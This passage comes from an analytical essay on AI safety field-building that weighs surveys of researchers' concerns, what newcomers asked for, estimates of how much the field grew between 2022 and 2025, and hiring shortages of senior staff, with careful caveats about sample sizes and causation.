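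The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4%) and disempowerment (1%) separately, so the share with worries of this general kind could be as high as 8%, though no single worry dominated.

Participation was low. The team invited 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, and the team acknowledges that they probably don't represent the field perfectly. Respondents answered in June and July 2024, so the survey doesn't reflect the rapid progress since then.

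A more recent sign of concern is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total a day later. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They chose to sign, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues saw the statement and declined, so the count doesn't show how common their view is. Someone can also want the option of slowing down without expecting a catastrophe. But the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In 2022 Hobbhahn told field-builders that they would often be among the first people to raise AI safety with a researcher, which is no longer likely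 at these companies.

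## What did the post say newcomers needed, and how has the field grown since?

In *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Jafari used the AISS and AGISF surveys to examine what holds back people who are already interested in AI safety. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects, while industry professionals more often wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and "signaling value", meaning credentials that would impress an employer. Industry professionals were also more concerned about funding, which surprised Jafari.

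This is less surprising given what each group would have to give up. Academics usually have a salary or stipend and some freedom to choose research topics, so they may lack a good problem to work on. An engineer at a company would usually have to leave a paid job.

Only 89 industry professionals and 31 academics answered the question about what would help them, so a gap between the two groups would have to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The comparison on missing information is weaker still because it includes only 38 people from one group and 27 from the other. The broad contrast is plausible, but there are too few answers to rank one need above another.

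Linsefors, who had worked at AISS, commented that a substantial share of respondents had asked for help that already existed. Linsefors estimated the share from memory at 20% to 70%, which is too wide a range to plan around. Linsefors's 2021 replies to respondents don't give a percentage, but they include examples. People asked for reading lists, online courses and a place that advertised jobs, and Linsefors could send them links to all of these. A field-builder who sees many requests for a reading list should therefore check whether people have heard of the existing ones before writing another.

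The AGISF survey asked 61 people what they planned to do after the course. The vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many also planned to read more, or to pursue a PhD or other degree. Only two (3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 11%) said they would seek funding.

Jafari also found this surprising, but people who don't plan to seek funding may still need it. Jobs come with a salary, fellowships usually pay a stipend, and many PhD places are funded, so most respondents planned to get money through an employer or a university. "Seeking funding" probably suggested applying for a grant to work independently, which few newcomers are ready to do. Some may not have known such grants existed.

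### What happened to people who took the course?

BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the course, later followed up on its 2022 intake in *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). It had received 450 applications and accepted 342 people, 18 of whom (5%) were working on AI safety at the time. By 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

The 342 are the people BlueDot offered a place, whether or not they finished. BlueDot kept poor attendance records in 2022, so it can only guess who came to the sessions. The share among people who completed the course could be higher than 36%, but some of the 123 may have had little to do with the course. BlueDot identified the 123 by looking through online profiles and a January 2024 alumni survey for signs of work motivated by AI safety, which leaves room for judgement.

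Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The course cost around £150,000, or about £440 per student. That is at least £7,500 for each person who would otherwise have done something else. This is cheap if BlueDot is right about those 20, but BlueDot is relying on their old career plans and their own later accounts.

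### How much has the field grown?

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers were working on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research. The two estimates imply growth of about 40% a year.

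McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. The search found 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. From 2010 to 2025, McAleese's fitted curves show the number of technical organisations growing by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. The figure for non-technical work is about 30%, though a straight line, which has no constant percentage rate, fitted those numbers well.

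Some of the apparent jump since 2022 comes from a more complete list. Counting only organisations that existed in 2022, the new technical list gives 386 staff for that year instead of 300. But 386 is probably too high, because McAleese gave each organisation the same number of staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The technical side of the field probably grew to between 1.6 and 2 times its 2022 size in three years. About 240 of its 604 active staff worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

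Readers found that McAleese's counts were too low in one case and too high in another. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said about 18 people worked there, not the 10 McAleese had counted. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant risks. The first reader also objected that many researchers work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that the total measures staff at AI safety organisations, so the number of people doing safety work is probably higher.

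*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of published material on hiring, reports that no reliable count of people in the field exists for 2026. In an undated comment, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn data showing a 91% rise in AI safety job adverts over twelve months. LinkedIn's category seems much broader than McAleese's, since its examples include child-safety analysts at technology companies.

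Training has also expanded quickly. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate for the entire field a year earlier. Kairos, which supports student groups and runs a mentoring programme called SPAR, raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. Kairos reports that SPAR has grown fivefold, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people in the next round.

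### Whom do employers struggle to find?

Many of these people will not easily find work in the field. At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation that hires too many beginners overloads its existing staff. Most organisations therefore look for people who can work independently from the start. To avoid bad hires, they rely heavily on past experience working with a candidate or a recommendation from someone they trust.

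AI may be making this worse for beginners. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

Earlier surveys had pointed to other shortages. Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts before a 2023 meeting of leading figures in effective altruism that they helped organise. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* describes what the leaders of 38 organisations said in 2025 about the people they wanted to hire.

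| Source | Evidence | Most wanted or hardest to find |
|---|---|---|
| Justen and colleagues | 19 of 54 experts invited in 2023 | Information security experts, followed by machine learning academics and promising PhD students |
| 80,000 Hours | Leaders of 38 organisations, 2025 | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI |
| MATS Research | 23 interviews, late 2025 | Senior researchers who can supervise others |
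| Żurek | Published material and some conversations, April 2026 | Research managers, senior operations staff, field-builders, grantmakers |

Żurek relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, including Teichman's interviews, so Żurek's agreement with those sources about senior researchers adds little independent evidence. Żurek also acknowledges having been in the field for only four months. Teichman calls the MATS report a synthesis of impressions. The 19 experts in the 2023 survey were people whom staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism knew well, and they answered quickly.

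Still, some form of shortage of experienced people appears in all four, and money alone does not seem to solve it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds to become many times larger but could not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000 (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, August 2026). METR had 35 staff at the time. It is an unusual employer because AI companies compete for the same researchers, but low pay does not easily explain its difficulty hiring.

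The industry professionals in the AISS survey were right to worry about credentials. Employers who rely on trusted references will easily overlook a good engineer nobody in the field knows, and a fellowship is now one of the main ways to get such a reference. Reading lists, which the academics wanted, are much easier to provide than a mentor's time.

This creates a problem for anyone who uses Jafari's findings to plan outreach, because the people who are easiest to recruit may not be the ones the field most lacks. Researchers with five years' experience or less were somewhat more worried about AI, which may make them easier to interest. But employers already turn away many junior applicants, and by Żurek's count, several fellowships accept fewer than 3% of the people who apply.

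Organisations need more than seniority, though. For senior operations jobs, Żurek heard that they mostly have to choose between juniors who share their aims and experienced people who don't. Generalist jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Organisations cause some of this shortage themselves by wanting both experience and deep knowledge of AI safety, which few people outside the field have had reason to acquire. One commenter was astonished by Żurek's claim that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism, and pointed to the environmental and labour movements.

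Some newer programmes are for experienced people. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. Arkose had aimed its calls at a similar group.

Field-building itself is short of people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes the shortage to research and policy attracting most people with the right skills. Żurek sees the same pattern among student group organisers, who are obvious candidates but mostly want to become researchers.

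### The case for recruiting juniors

Junior researchers are the most likely source of future mentors. Hobbhahn was still a PhD student when Jafari drew on his advice, and he later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo grew out of the MATS fellowship and had 19 staff in 2025, by McAleese's count. If the field had recruited only established researchers in 2022, it might have missed him.

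Many jobs also require less experience than the interviews with research organisations suggest. Several leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. They also thought one to three years of experience was plenty for policy work. MATS Research found that even in technical research, employers most wanted people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, which a good junior researcher can do. That demand may not last if AI runs more of the experiments.

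Selection is also unreliable. Żurek notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that overworked staff have little time for each application. Fellowships probably reject some people who would have done well. Żurek suggests that rejection emails could list similar programmes that are still open, which would also help with the problem Linsefors noticed in 2021.

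The strength of this case depends on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who starts now may need five years or more to become a good supervisor. If advanced AI arrives before then, experienced people from other fields are more valuable, even though they are harder to persuade.

### Who can take credit for the growth?

The field's growth is not evidence that Jafari's post influenced anyone. In McAleese's data, the technical side began to grow rapidly around 2020, two years before the post appeared. Later growth may also have had other causes. ChatGPT had just come out when the post was published, and governments soon set up new bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which together account for about 125 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count.

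Training programmes have a better claim to having caused some of the growth, but nobody knows how much. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety, but a programme that selects highly motivated people from a large pool would have a high figure even if it taught them nothing. Programmes' results can also overlap, because someone who joined a student group, took BlueDot's course and then went through MATS could be counted by all three.

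The number of jobs also matters. When hundreds of people apply for one position, a programme graduate who gets it may only displace another applicant. The field still benefits if the graduate is better at the job or can start sooner, but it has not gained an extra worker. Programmes that produce supervisors or founders are more likely to enlarge the field, because those people create positions for others.

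BlueDot turned away about 108 applicants in 2022. Comparing the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected with those it narrowly accepted would test the course better than asking alumni what they would have done without it. But with so few people near the cutoff, only a very large effect would be detectable.
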